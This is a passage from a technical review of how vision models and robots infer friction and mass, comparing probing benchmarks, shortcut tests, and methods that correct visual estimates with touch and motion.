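Mehta and Baviskar compared eight representations (ways of turning a clip into numbers). V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE are encoders trained on video. VC-1, R3M and DINOv2 process each frame separately. The other three are raw pixels, the differences between successive frames, and an untrained vision transformer with random weights. They kept all encoders frozen and used a linear model, which took these numbers and the puck's speed as inputs, to predict the logarithm of the distance over 2,000 simulated episodes.

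The score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. The puck's speed alone gave 0.524. With the two earlier slides, V-JEPA 2 reached 0.995. When the researchers swapped in the slides of a different box, its score fell to 0.503, so the whole gain had come from the motion of the right box and not from anything all such clips have in common.

The swap worked equally well for every representation, which exposed a problem with the first version of the scene. It had a fixed camera, fixed lighting and an empty table. In the second version, the researchers varied the camera position, lighting, floor colour and two distracting objects from clip to clip, but kept the physics the same. They also used the linear model to choose a puck speed that would make the box slide a given distance, and measured how far the actual slide was from that distance.

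| Representation | R², fixed scene | R², varied scene | R², varied scene, swapped slides | Typical miss, varied scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.995 | 0.974 | 0.470 | 4.0 mm |
| Frame differences | 0.996 | 0.944 | 0.473 | 5.7 mm |
| VideoMAE | 0.994 | 0.912 | 0.474 | 7.1 mm |
| Raw pixels | 0.996 | 0.861 | 0.477 | 8.5 mm |
| VC-1 | 0.985 | 0.712 | 0.470 | 13.2 mm |
| R3M | 0.990 | 0.703 | 0.472 | 12.7 mm |
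| DINOv2 | 0.980 | 0.673 | 0.476 | 13.5 mm |
| Untrained network | 0.977 | 0.476 | 0.476 | 19.6 mm |

All eight lie within 0.020 of each other in the fixed scene but spread over 0.498 in the varied scene. There, the untrained network's error is about as large as that of a method that ignores the box (19.0 mm).

With a fixed camera, a box that has slid 10 cm always ends up at the same place in the image, so a linear model can read the distance from which pixels the box covers. It can still do this from the outputs of an untrained encoder, because the encoder transforms the pixels in the same way every time and rarely gives similar outputs for two different positions. If the camera moves between clips, the same shift in pixels can correspond to different distances. The encoder then has to separate the motion of the box from the change in viewpoint, which random weights don't do.

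Even the varied scene is a modest test of physical understanding. Raw pixels still score 0.861, and frame differences score higher than every trained encoder except V-JEPA 2. Mehta and Baviskar suspect that the camera moved too little to prevent such simple methods from picking up the box's motion.

### What a probe can and cannot show

Many studies test for physical knowledge with a linear probe. If the probe can predict friction from an encoder's output, the output contains information about friction. But a planner that receives the same output may not use that information. CALIPER demonstrates twice how much the information in an output can differ from the information a planner uses.

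A friction probe's score can depend on how the frames of a clip are combined. The probe scored an R² of 0.361 when the researchers averaged an untrained network's outputs across frames, and 0.672 when they concatenated them instead, although the network's predictions of sliding distance did not improve. With concatenated outputs, the trained encoders VC-1 and DINOv2 scored 0.633 and 0.451, so a developer who chose an encoder by this probe would have preferred the untrained network to both.

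The second demonstration removes information about mass from the representation. The researchers fitted a probe for mass, deleted the direction it used, and repeated this until no linear probe could find the mass. They then refitted the distance predictor. If its predictions get worse, they depended on the deleted information.

| Representation | Mass probe R² | Change after erasing mass, fixed scene | Change after erasing mass, varied scene |
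|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 0.983 | −0.001 | −0.350 |
| Frame differences | 0.986 | −0.306 | −0.373 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.965 | −0.219 | −0.333 |
| R3M | 0.930 | −0.004 | −0.208 |

Raw pixels and frame differences have almost the same probe score, but in the fixed scene, erasing mass information causes no loss for raw pixels and a large loss for frame differences. Mehta and Baviskar attribute this to redundancy. Raw pixels record the box's position in every frame, so the distance can still be recovered from other parts of the representation after one part is erased. Those other parts are less useful when the scene varies. Deleting the same number of random directions caused a loss of at most 0.006, so deletion alone does not explain the larger losses.

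Erasure can miss information because it removes only what a linear probe can find. For V-JEPA 2, erasing friction reduced performance by just 0.023 in the fixed scene, even though the friction probe scored 0.904. That fits the physics of the task, since the predictor needs the distance of an earlier slide but not a separate value for friction.

Another option is to disable part of the network. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, probed every layer of V-JEPA 2 with pairs of possible and impossible clips. Accuracy jumped from near chance to about 85–95% roughly a third of the way through the network, then declined towards the output. Suppressing the local processing of certain attention heads at that depth substantially lowered performance on the physics task but hardly affected still-image classification. The network evidently needs those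 heads to build up information about whether a clip is physically possible. The result doesn't show whether a robot's planner would use that information, particularly if the planner receives only the last layer.

Probe scores also depend on the clips used. Hristov and colleagues' probe on V-JEPA 2 scored only 57.9% on a harder set of possible and impossible events, where chance is 50%. A probe on the same model was 97.7% accurate at identifying which of four colour and lighting versions a clip belonged to.

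### Three checks on the test itself

Mehta and Baviskar recommend three checks before anyone uses such a benchmark to rank models.

1. Change the property in the simulator with no model involved, and publish how much the outcome moves.
2. Score an untrained network and raw pixels alongside the best model. If all three are within a few hundredths, the scene is determining the score.
3. Run a swap or an erasure before claiming that a model uses a property.

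They arrived at the first one by auditing an earlier benchmark of their own. It combined four tasks with five properties, and in 13 of the 20 combinations, changing the property made practically no difference to the outcome. In two of the four tasks, the object fell onto a surface from above, and neither mass nor friction affects a free fall. The rigidity setting had no effect in the simulator, so every "rigid" and "deformable" pair was the same scene twice. A model's sensitivity score in these cases would have been meaningless, and the results would not have shown the problem.

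CALIPER is a small simulated world with rigid boxes and one collision per clip. A linear predictor may miss information that a larger network could extract. The varied scene also needs a wider camera view, which makes the box look smaller, so it is unclear whether the scene's variety or the box's smaller apparent size caused the drop in scores.

In CALIPER, colour is independent of mass and friction in all the data, including the data used to fit the predictor, so colour doesn't help the predictor estimate either property. CALIPER therefore tests whether an encoder preserves the evidence from motion, but not whether a model would ignore that evidence if colour had predicted mass in training. One could test this by linking colour to mass in the data used to fit the predictor and removing the link in the test data.

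### Earlier designs

*CoPhy* (Baradel, Neverova and colleagues, 2019) had already used motion to reveal hidden properties. It shows a model a complete simulated event, such as a tower of blocks falling over, then moves or removes a block in the starting image and asks the model to predict where everything will end up. The masses and friction coefficients stay the same but can't be read from the new image. *CoPhy* ensures that at least two combinations of hidden properties lead to clearly different outcomes for each set-up, and that about half of the altered towers stay up.

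The proposed network, which uses the first event, had an average squared position error of 0.294 on towers of three blocks, compared with 0.318 for a similar network that received only the altered start. The gap was smaller for combinations of hidden properties missing from training, with errors of 0.289 and 0.298. A tower's visible arrangement evidently determines most of what happens to it. The first event helped far more in a scenario with colliding objects, where the error was 0.173 with it and 0.701 without it.

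Towers were difficult partly because the test was flawed. If the first tower stays up, its blocks may be light or heavy, and no model can determine which. *Filtered-CoPhy* (Janny, Baradel and colleagues, 2022) corrected this by simulating every possible combination of masses and discarding any case in which another combination would have produced the same first event but a different second one. A network given the blocks' true positions then classified the masses correctly 84% of the time, compared with 56% without the filter and 50% by guessing. A tester could easily have mistaken the poor results on the unfiltered towers, which were partly due to missing information, for a failure to reason.

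*Physion++* (Tung, Ding and colleagues, 2023) uses matched pairs of clips. The two scenes in a pair look identical at the start of the prediction phase but have opposite outcomes because of a hidden difference in mass, friction, elasticity or deformability. An earlier part of each clip reveals the property. A model that relied only on the matching frame would give the same answer for both clips, so it would get one of each pair right, or 50% overall.

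The researchers tested each model with and without the revealing part. SlotFormer, the best video-based model, scored 56.7% with it and 56.2% without it. People scored about 60%. The revealing part clearly helped only a model that received the true 3D state and object properties from the simulator, raising its score on mass from 60.1% to 75.9%.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem that the video models ignored hidden properties. Even when the clip included the outcome, the models scored only 55.5% to 65.1%. A model that can't reliably report whether two objects touched, even when the video shows it, would score poorly in the main test however well it inferred friction.

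Newer systems still often fail on these clips. In *PhysMind*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested two systems on 384 of them. GPT-5.5 scored 58.1%, and their own system, which reconstructs the scene and fits the physics to it, scored 59.6%, a difference of six clips.

Hristov and colleagues measured V-JEPA 2's prediction error on altered versions of the Physion++ clips about mass. The error fell when they changed the hue of a whole clip, which leaves the physics untouched, and usually rose when they repeated a single frame so that nothing moved. If a developer used this error to flag unexpected physical behaviour, colour would also affect the result.

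### Information that is present but unused

In the tests above, the answer is hidden until something moves. *EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested robots on hazards that are visible from the start. Each scene comes in three versions with the same objects and instruction. In the safe version, the obvious action completes the task. In the hazardous version, the objects are arranged so that this action causes harm. In the third version, the objects are rearranged to look about as unusual as in the hazardous one, but the action remains harmless.

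Five robot policies, which turn images into movements, acted hazardously in 83.4% of the hazardous scenes on average, and in no more than 1.4% of the harmlessly rearranged ones. Depending on the policy, 83% to 90% of their actions were identical in the safe and hazardous versions. People who judged 30 of the scenes from the same images and instructions were 95.7% accurate, so visual ambiguity can't be the main reason the policies acted hazardously.

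Policies could achieve the low rate in the harmless version by repeating the usual action without detecting the rearrangement, because the researchers had confirmed in advance that this action does no damage there. The control rules out the possibility that an unusual layout by itself makes the robots clumsy. It doesn't show which features the policies relied on, and the hazards concern how objects are arranged, not friction or mass.

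A model's output can also fail to reflect a property stated in its prompt. *PhysicsLENS* (Milkey, Sagar et al., 2026) gave four video generators the same starting image and task with different descriptions. One description said that the contents of a teapot were as thick as molasses. Human raters found 47 of the 119 videos physically plausible, but 34 of those 47 did not reflect the stated property. In the teapot example, one generator showed the tea pouring like water, and its video got the highest rating for plausibility.

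One generator accounted for 21 of the 34, partly because its robots often moved too little to show the property. Without that generator, the share falls to 13 of 26, or half, so a realistic-looking prediction is still poor evidence that the model took the stated viscosity or mass into account.

### What attention maps can prove

Developers often look for shortcuts by laying a heat map over the image. An attention map shows how much weight the network gives each region, and a gradient map shows where small changes to the input would most affect the output. If a road-friction network's map highlights the snowy verge, that is a good reason to suspect a shortcut.

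A heat map cannot prove that a model relies on a spurious cue, and a map that highlights the road does not rule it out, because heat maps show where the relevant pixels are but not which of their features matters. A network that detects frost and one that mistakes overexposed asphalt for snow could both highlight the same patch of road.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested several kinds of explanation on networks with known shortcuts. They added a cue to the training images of one class, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to other images and measured how often the network's prediction switched to that class. They classed a network as relying on the cue if its prediction switched more than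 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time.

Heat maps could reveal the tag and the stripes when the researchers already knew what to look for, but were less effective for the blurred background. They also sometimes highlighted a cue in networks that did not rely on it. In a study with 200 participants, none of the explanation methods helped people detect a shortcut they had not been told about. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares explanations differently and argues that this conclusion is too broad and that some methods may detect unknown cues. For friction, the result for blur is the most worrying, because motion blur, exposure and haze all vary with speed and weather, and none of them has a specific location that a heat map could highlight.

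Changing what a model receives gives stronger evidence. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) blocked two robot policies from using the image or the instruction while generating actions. For the policy π0.5, blocking the image cut success on one set of simulated tasks from 93.5% to zero, while blocking the instruction made almost no difference on three of four sets. The other policy, OpenVLA, failed completely without the instruction. Attention maps alone would not have revealed this difference, because both policies attended to relevant regions.

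*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that the layout of a model's attention barely predicted whether its answer was right. But hiding the 30% of image patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in one model and 11.3 in another, so the answers did depend on those patches.

Hiding part of an image also makes it look unlike the training images, which can cause errors by itself. *See like a Robot* (2026) controls for this by hiding the same number of points elsewhere. Its robot policy still succeeded in 51.5% of trials when a mask of the same shape covered an irrelevant area, and in 52.5% when the hidden points were scattered at random. Success was lower when the mask covered the robot and the target object. The corresponding test for a road-friction estimator would replace the snowy verge with a green one in one set of images and change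 an equally large area of sky in another.

### What is missing for real friction and mass

Simulations separate appearance from friction or mass most cleanly, because a researcher can change a friction coefficient without changing the starting image. Real data are much scarcer. The household-object dataset used to test several friction estimators has friction measurements for only six of its 15 objects. Tests on new roads change the surface, surroundings, weather and often the camera at once, so they can show that a model fails but not which cue caused the failure.

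Mass is the easier property to vary independently of appearance in real objects, because anyone can fill identical containers with different things, as with the rice bottle and the drinks cans. But when the outside gives no clue to the mass, such objects test whether a robot is cautious or takes a measurement, and can't expose a visual shortcut. Exposing one requires an object with both a misleading cue and a usable one, such as a foam block printed to look like brick, with its pores still visible at the edges. The visually deceptive objects that misled one vision-only model come closer to this.

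Friction is harder to test because wax, water or dust that changes a tile's grip usually changes its look as well. A crossed test would need surfaces treated so that gloss, colour and grip vary independently, and grip would have to be remeasured with the same foot or tyre whenever wear or humidity might have changed it. The design in *New Evidence, Same Choice* (2026) could be a useful addition. Its simulated problems cross two masses with two values of friction, all equally likely, and the model must choose which further measurement would settle the question. On real objects, such a design would require the model to distinguish a heavy box on a slippery table from a light one on a rough table, which CALIPER does not.

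The number of trials needed is another obstacle. If a robot handles 20 objects in one cell without a failure, its true failure rate there could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Bringing that limit down to 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, or 1,200 for a table with four cells. Each trial must use a surface or object that someone has measured.

Testers could also plant a shortcut to check whether their test would catch it. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) describes such training data for a real robot arm. All demonstrations with a banana were filmed from the left with a yellow tablecloth, and all those with a watermelon from the right without one. For friction, testers could train an estimator on slippery blue mats and grippy red ones, then swap the colours. If the test did not flag that estimator, a good score for any other would be weak evidence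 that it does not rely on appearance.

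## Correcting visual estimates with touch and motion

When a tyre slips or a box lifts more easily than expected, the robot gets evidence that doesn't depend on how the scene looks. Contact can therefore correct a visual estimate whether the error came from a spurious correlation or from visual ambiguity. The size of the correction depends on how confident the visual estimate was.

### What one slip changes

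Bayes' rule combines the two sources. The image supplies the odds that the road is icy. The contact measurement supplies a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that measurement on ice divided by its probability on wet asphalt:

odds of ice after contact = odds of ice from the image × likelihood ratio

In the braking example, 5% of the dark, wet-looking roads were ice, so the odds of ice based on the image alone are 1 to 19. If the wheels are 20 times as likely to slip on ice as on the others during a short press on the brakes, one slip raises the odds to 20 to 19, a 51% chance of ice.

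Now suppose the estimator has learned the snowy-verge shortcut. The verges on this road are green, so it puts the chance of ice at 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999. The same slip raises the odds to 20 to 999, a chance of only 2%.

| Evidence | Chance of ice, starting from 5% | Chance of ice, starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 5% | 0.1% |
| One slip | 51% | 2% |
| Two slips | 95% | 29% |
| Three slips | 99.8% | 89% |

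With the shortcut, the estimated probability of ice is still below 50% after two slips. An initial estimate of exactly 0% would stay at zero after any number of slips, because updating multiplies the odds. The table also assumes that the slips are independent. Two slips a tenth of a second apart on the same patch share most of their causes, so together they may provide little more evidence than one.

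The difference affects planning. At a 51% chance of ice, even a planner that averages the worst half of outcomes uses a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.1. At 2%, a planner that averages only the worst 5% uses about 0.40 and predicts a stopping distance of about 50 m from 20 m/s. Stopping on ice from that speed takes 204 m.

A wheel that holds is also evidence, but often weak. Suppose the ratio of 20 comes from an 80% chance of slipping on ice and a 4% chance on wet asphalt. If the wheels hold, the chance of ice falls from 5% to 1.1%. In gentle driving, the chances of slipping might be 2% on ice and 0.1% on wet asphalt. The ratio for a slip is still 20, but the wheels nearly always hold on both surfaces, so holding lowers the chance of ice only from 5% to 4.9%. For the same reason, the walking robot that labelled its own images needed a foot-swiping gait.

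*You've Got to Feel It To Believe It* (2024) applies Bayesian updates to friction and material labels together. Its probability distributions keep their form after an update, so the robot can calculate the result directly without further training. Physical measurements also revise the material labels, which made them more accurate than labels from vision alone. In one task, a legged robot switches to a stable, static gait when the expected friction falls below a threshold. In the road example, the expected μ after one slip is 0.34 without the shortcut and 0.59 with it, so with a threshold of 0.4, the shortcut would prevent the switch to safer behaviour.

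When both sources give a number with an uncertainty, a common method weights each number by the inverse of its variance. *Phys2Real* (2025) combines two estimates of an object's centre of mass according to their relative uncertainty. One comes from GPT-5, which receives a picture of the object, and the other from a network that uses data from the robot's interaction with it. If the interaction has revealed little, the system gives more weight to the estimate from the picture.

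Weighting by uncertainty works only if the stated uncertainties are realistic. Suppose the image gives a μ of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and contact gives 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The weighted average is 0.5, close to the image's wrong value, because the image estimate's stated standard deviation is half that of the contact estimate. With the realistic mean and standard deviation from the braking example (0.575 and 0.109), the average would be 0.32, which is safer but still fits neither surface.

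### A test with deceptive objects

The vision-only model mentioned earlier, whose accuracy fell from 95% to 18%, comes from *Low-Cost Gating-Based Vision and Proprioception Fusion for Object Property Classification* by Zhu and Meng. They made 16 objects and collected over 800 samples with a robot arm. Each sample contains one overhead photograph taken before the grasp, and the position, load, current and speed of the arm's motors while it grasped and lifted the object.

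In the training set, colours and textures correlated closely with mass, stiffness and material. These correlations did not hold for the test objects. For example, a test object could look identical to a heavy training object but be light. The models had to choose among three classes of mass, four of stiffness and five of material.

Zhu and Meng compared four models. One used only the photograph and another only the motor signals. Plain fusion passed both to a shared network. Gated fusion first adjusted the features from the photograph:

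adjusted visual features = g × visual features + (1 − g) × neutral features

A small network calculates g, a number between 0 and 1, from a summary of the photograph and the motor signals. The photograph passes through unchanged when g is 1, but learned neutral features replace it completely when g is 0, so the answer then depends on the motor signals. The model was also trained to predict all three properties from the motor signals alone, which stopped it from underusing them in favour of the photograph.

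The table gives average accuracy over five training runs. The last three columns are for the deceptive objects.

| Model | Familiar objects | Deceptive objects (± standard deviation) | Mass | Stiffness | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision only | 95.39% | 18.00% ± 6.16 | 17.17% | 17.83% | 19.00% |
| Proprioception only | 95.29% | 87.89% ± 1.62 | 100.00% | 81.00% | 82.67% |
| Plain fusion | 99.31% | 85.56% ± 8.39 | 87.67% | 84.50% | 84.50% |
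| Gated fusion | 99.71% | 97.61% ± 3.68 | 100.00% | 95.17% | 97.67% |

The vision-only model classified mass correctly for 17% of the deceptive objects, compared with the 33% expected from guessing uniformly among three classes, so it was relying on a misleading cue. The low score doesn't show that the model failed to use a better visual cue, because some of the objects may also have been visually ambiguous.

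Plain fusion did no better than the motor signals alone. Its average was 2.3 percentage points lower, a small difference compared with its spread of 8.4 points between runs. For mass, adding the photograph lowered accuracy from 100% to about 88%. The photograph had seemed to help on familiar objects, so a developer who tested only on those would have preferred plain fusion to the motor signals alone.

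Gated fusion did best, but the study doesn't show that the gate closed when the two sources disagreed. Zhu and Meng report a single gate value of 0.589, with no separate values for familiar and deceptive objects. One training term keeps the gate value away from 0 and 1, so a value near the middle may partly reflect that term. They also didn't report results for the gate without the extra predictions from motor signals, and those predictions may account for some of the gain.

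Even a gate that stayed half open could reduce the damage from a shortcut. The equivalent in the road example is halving the logarithm of the visual odds. The shortcut's odds of 1 to 999 become about 1 to 32, and one slip then raises the chance of ice to 39% instead of 2%. However, the halving also raises a correct visual estimate of a 5% chance of ice to 19% before any contact, so the car would slow down more than necessary on all roads with that appearance.

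The test also covers few kinds of deception, because it used only 16 objects. Repeated lifts of one object provide little evidence about others, and the spread between training runs does not measure how much the result would change with a new set of objects. If four of the 16 were test objects, a model that consistently failed on one of them would lose 25 percentage points of accuracy. The experiment is good evidence that adding touch to a network doesn't automatically remove a visual shortcut. But it doesn't cover friction, and it provides only weak evidence that gated fusion would be 97.6% accurate on objects in general.

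### From one touch to the whole object

Combining a camera with touch to estimate friction is an older idea. In *Probabilistic Surface Friction Estimation Based on Visual and Haptic Measurements*, Nguyen Le, Verdoja and colleagues (2020) had a robot arm slide a plastic finger once across an object while a person held the object still. A force sensor measured the sideways and pressing forces, whose ratio gave μ along the path. The system then learned how colour correlated with friction on that object and used this to estimate μ on the parts it had not touched.

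The experiments covered 15 objects, 11 of them made of several materials. On a yellow ceramic mug with a rubber band, the system assigned higher friction to the rubber than to the ceramic. It also assigned similar friction to toy blocks of different colours, which a purely visual method might have treated as different materials.

The method assumes that parts that look alike have similar friction. To test this, the researchers covered half of a cork trivet with wallpaper that looked like wood. The system estimated the same friction for both halves, but it reported high uncertainty for part of the trivet because the measurements along the finger's path varied. The researchers suggest touching such areas again. Unlike the visual ensembles that agreed about the icy road, the system could report the problem because its contact measurements conflicted.

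In a grasping test with a force of 20 N, five grasps on a high-friction area succeeded, while grasps planned as if friction were the same everywhere failed. Local friction can therefore decide whether a grasp holds. But because the researchers deliberately chose the failing grasps from the slippery side, the test doesn't show how often the method would improve ordinary grasps.

### Mass and friction from one push

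*PhyPush* (Fujii, Figueredo and colleagues, 2026) estimates an object's mass and friction without a camera or force sensor. A robot arm pushes the object once across a table, and a network estimates both properties from the speed of the arm's tip during the first 0.6 seconds after impact.

A steady push alone could not separate mass from the friction coefficient, μ. At constant speed, the arm only has to overcome the friction force, μ × mass × g, which depends on the product of the two. Just after impact, however, the object is still accelerating, and the force needed to accelerate it depends on its mass. Fujii and colleagues built both relationships into the training loss, which penalizes mass estimates that don't fit the simulated force and acceleration after impact, and friction estimates that don't fit the friction force during sliding.

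The network was trained on 12,550 simulated pushes of one cube, with masses from 0.2 to 2 kg and μ from 0.15 to 0.5. The table compares normalised errors (lower is better) for one version of the network and an earlier method that also received exact forces and the object's speed.

| Test pushes | Mass, PhyPush | Mass, with force data | Friction, PhyPush | Friction, with force data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
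| Within the training range | 0.024 | 0.004 | 0.054 | 0.013 |
| Heavier objects | 0.207 | 0.217 | 0.164 | 0.094 |
| Higher friction | 0.034 | 0.045 | 0.168 | 0.149 |
| Both | 0.198 | 0.220 | 0.128 | 0.318 |

Force data gave much better results within the training range. PhyPush did better when both properties were outside it, but its mass error there was about eight times as high as on familiar pushes. A network that uses contact measurements can therefore fail on an unfamiliar weight, much as an image network can fail on an unfamiliar road.

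The researchers then used the network on a real arm without retraining, with ten pushes for each of 47 combinations of object, surface and weight. The estimates followed the measured values more closely with the physics-based loss than without it. The researchers also report that the network tended to underestimate mass and overestimate friction. These errors can mask each other in the predicted friction force. If the estimate of mass is 20% too low and the estimate of μ is 20% too high, the predicted force is only 4% too low.

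A robot that then lifts the object would still use too little force because of the mass error. It also couldn't use the estimated μ to choose its grip, since that value describes the object's friction with the table, not with the robot's fingers. The method also assumes that mass is evenly distributed and that the push goes through the object's centre, so its estimates could be wrong for a half-full bottle.

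### Terrain maps that change during a walk

A walking robot can test the ground with one foot and apply the result to similar-looking ground ahead. In *See-Touch-Predict* (Lin, Li and Gao, 2025), a four-legged robot presses a front foot down, then rubs it backwards with a force of about 15 N. A network trained in simulation estimates μ from joint readings, and the system assigns that value to all mapped ground with the same visual texture.

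The friction estimates ranked real surfaces correctly from slippery (μ of 0.17) to rough (1.03). They were most accurate on slippery ground and too high on rough ground. In a separate test with 21 terrain types, the system grouped the images of 18 correctly and split the other three into several groups. It never merged two types, an error that would have given one the friction of the other.

That test covers terrains that people can tell apart. The system would group a dry tile with a wet one that has the same visible texture, and assign both the friction of whichever the robot touched first. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot correct an assigned value. An operator also has to start each test.

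*Learning physical characteristics like animals for legged robots* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2023) addresses conflicts between how terrain looks and how it feels, using a 330 kg six-legged robot. The system groups terrain separately by look and by feel, then stores links between the groups. Each link strengthens when a step confirms it and weakens when a step contradicts it. A link is fully active above a strength of 0.85, and the system deletes it at 0.15 or below.

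In one indoor test, the robot crossed a blanket on a hard floor and later reached the same kind of blanket on soft foam. Over several touches of the second blanket, it learned to associate blankets with soft ground instead of firm ground. In another test, gravel covered a hole. The robot felt the gravel give way, changed its estimate and avoided the area. With a fixed visual model, it continued to treat the gravel as safe even after sinking badly.

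Xu and colleagues also simulated ten environments in which the terrain's properties changed but its appearance stayed similar. The robot with the adjustable links completed every task without severe slips or jolts, but took longer. The fixed model had learned from terrain whose properties did not change, so it was unlikely to do well.

Replacing a link has a drawback that these tests don't cover. Once "soft" has replaced "firm", the system predicts that every such blanket is soft, even the one on the hard floor. If the measurements came in the opposite order, several firm steps could overwrite the record of a dangerous one. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues avoid this by keeping both measurements. They also show how to weight stored measurements by distance as well as by appearance, so that a slip would affect predictions for the next few metres more than for a similar-looking road elsewhere.

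#### Snow over grass

*CART* (Singh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests a case where the surface looks like one terrain and feels like another. Its system combines images, ground shape and proprioception into an internal summary called context, which it uses to adjust a legged robot's speed and body height every 0.4 seconds.

Singh and colleagues walked Spot, a four-legged robot, over slushy snow lying on grass, then compared the recorded context with typical examples for snow and for grass. The context was closest to snow at the start and moved closer to grass as the robot walked, while a vision-only method labelled the ground as snow. They conclude that the feel of each step corrected for the ground's misleading appearance.

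This was one analysis of recorded data, and changes in the images could also explain the shift. The context includes the images, which may have changed as the robot crossed snow, slush and grass. Repeating the analysis with the visual part held constant would show how much of the shift came from the feet. The researchers also did not measure whether the shift made the robot safer on the snow.

The system's performance figures come from other tests. In simulation, it raised the average success rate by 5% and reduced body oscillation by up to 41%. On real outdoor terrain, it reduced oscillation by up to 22%, with seven runs per method. The simulated terrains had no distinctive visual appearance, and the system chose its commands there from depth and proprioception, so those gains don't measure how well it corrects for misleading appearance.

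In another simulation, the researchers switched off the terrain sensing at intervals. The robot shook less with the system than without it in four of five runs, and its feet slipped less in three. This supports the narrower claim that proprioception remains useful when the other sensors fail.

### Learning from each footstep

A robot can also use its steps to retrain the visual estimator. Bricarello and colleagues' footstep system pairs the outcome of each step with an image of that spot taken before the foot landed. The image must be no more than five seconds old and cover the same 5 cm square. The network therefore learns only from what the camera could see when a prediction would have been useful.

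Continual training can make a network forget what it learned, so each update mixes in examples from earlier steps. The system uses the updated network only if it predicts recent steps better and its score on a reference set of older steps worsens by at most 0.15%.

The researchers took a network trained only on a laboratory floor and gave it 951 usable footsteps on artificial grass, textured foam and plain foam. Its error on each new surface fell by about 1.7% on average. Its error on the laboratory floor rose by 0.80% with the check on older steps and by 0.92% without it. On the reference set, the check reduced the loss in score from 0.79% to 0.61%, which is the 23.1% improvement the paper highlights.

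These changes are small and come from one recorded sequence, which the researchers repeated with five random starting points. They show that the network can keep learning with little forgetting, but they are weak evidence that a few hundred steps make it much better on new terrain. The image encoder also stays frozen, which limits the new cues the network can learn.

The check on older steps could delay a necessary correction. If the laboratory floor became slippery without looking different, an update that predicted the new slips would give worse predictions for the old steps on the dry floor, and the system might therefore reject it. Xu and colleagues' robot would have the opposite problem, since it adapts quickly but can lose what it learned on the dry floor.

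### When contact comes too late

A robot can measure a surface by contact only after reaching it. By the stopping formula used for the car, a robot walking at 0.5 m/s on ice with a μ of 0.1 would stop within 13 cm if it kept its balance, while a car at 20 m/s on the same ice needs 204 m. The robot can also test the ground with one foot while the others stand on a known surface, whereas the car has all four wheels on the road.

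The car could test the road by braking briefly. Braking at 1.5 m/s² requires a μ of about 0.15, so the wheels would slip on ice. In 0.3 seconds, the car would travel 6 m and slow by less than 0.5 m/s. The test covers only those 6 m. If the wheels grip, ice is less likely on the similar road just ahead, but a bridge 100 m away could still be frozen.

The touch sensor in the rice task helped because the robot already held the bottle and had not yet tilted it. A robot about to grasp a fragile cup has no touch reading yet, so it has to start gently and tighten its grip as it learns more.

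Measuring a surface through gentle contact takes time. *Adaptive Locomotion on Mud through Proprioceptive Sensing of Substrate Properties* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that pulls itself through mud with two flippers. A few percentage points more water can make firm mud give way, and the difference is hard to judge by eye. At every stride, the robot estimates the mud's strength from its motor currents and adjusts how deep the flippers go. It inserts them at 0.1 m/s to get accurate readings, compared with 0.5 m/s for its other movements.

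The table shows its average speed in three mixtures, with three trials per setting.

| Flipper depth | Medium mud | Weak, wet mud | Strong, sticky mud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 cm | 7.6 cm/s | 2.1 cm/s | 7.2 cm/s |
| Always 5 cm | 6.6 cm/s | 5.5 cm/s | 3.0 cm/s |
| Adjusted at each stride | 6.4 cm/s | 5.1 cm/s | 7.2 cm/s |

In each mud mixture, the robot moved at least as fast at one of the fixed flipper depths as it did with adjustment. But no fixed depth worked in every mixture, because shallow flippers slipped in weak mud and deep ones got stuck in sticky mud. With adjustment, the robot averaged 6.2 cm/s over the whole track. A rail guided its body, so the test did not cover tilting or steering.

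Liu and colleagues also found that good footing can make the estimate of mud strength less accurate. With the flippers 5 cm deep in wet mud, the mud held firm and the body moved forward, but the estimated sideways strength was only half the true value. At 3 cm, the mud gave way, so the estimate was close to the true value but the robot barely advanced. They corrected the deeper readings by accounting for the drag on the body.

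### Deciding whether to probe

A test is worth its cost only if the result could change what the robot does next. Ghosh (2026), in *Motion Belief Action*, turns this into a rule for robots that open doors and drawers. Before pulling, the robot can give the part a light push. The value of doing so is

value of pushing first = chance that it moves × value of acting then + chance that it stays × value of acting then − cost of the push

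The robot pushes first only if the value of doing so exceeds the value of acting immediately. In one example, it could pull a drawer with up to 13.7 N. Two similar drawers nearby had needed 9.9 and 8.8 N, so the system estimated about 9.8 N for this one and did not push first. The drawer opened at 8.6 N.

Ghosh evaluated the rule on pulls that a person had made with a force-sensing gripper at 17 locations. The option of a light push did not help in the main settings, and it made results slightly worse over the wider range of settings. Earlier measurements of similar parts had usually determined the decision already. Doors and drawers in one kitchen often share fittings, so this is weaker evidence about roads or containers with unknown contents.

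The rule also depends on the robot's existing estimate, so a shortcut can cause harm in a second way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot loses 100 points for crossing an icy patch, 3 for taking a detour and 1 for a test that identifies the surface. If the chance of ice is 5%, it loses 5 points on average by crossing untested. It loses only 1.15 on average by testing first and taking the detour only on ice, so the robot should test.

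An estimator that uses the snowy-verge shortcut puts the chance at 0.1%. With that estimate, the expected loss is 0.1 points for crossing without a test and about 1 point for testing first. The robot therefore crosses without a test, which actually loses 5 points on average, and it gets its first contact measurement when it is already on the ice.

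## Changing the training data and objective

Before the robot touches anything, developers can also try to weaken a shortcut by changing the training images or the loss function.

In the colour and gloss example, colour was right in 95% of training cases but only 50% of cases at the new site, while gloss was right in 80% of cases in both settings. If the developer changes the training data so that colour is right only half the time, its log-odds weight becomes ln(0.50 ÷ 0.50) = 0, and the estimator uses only gloss.

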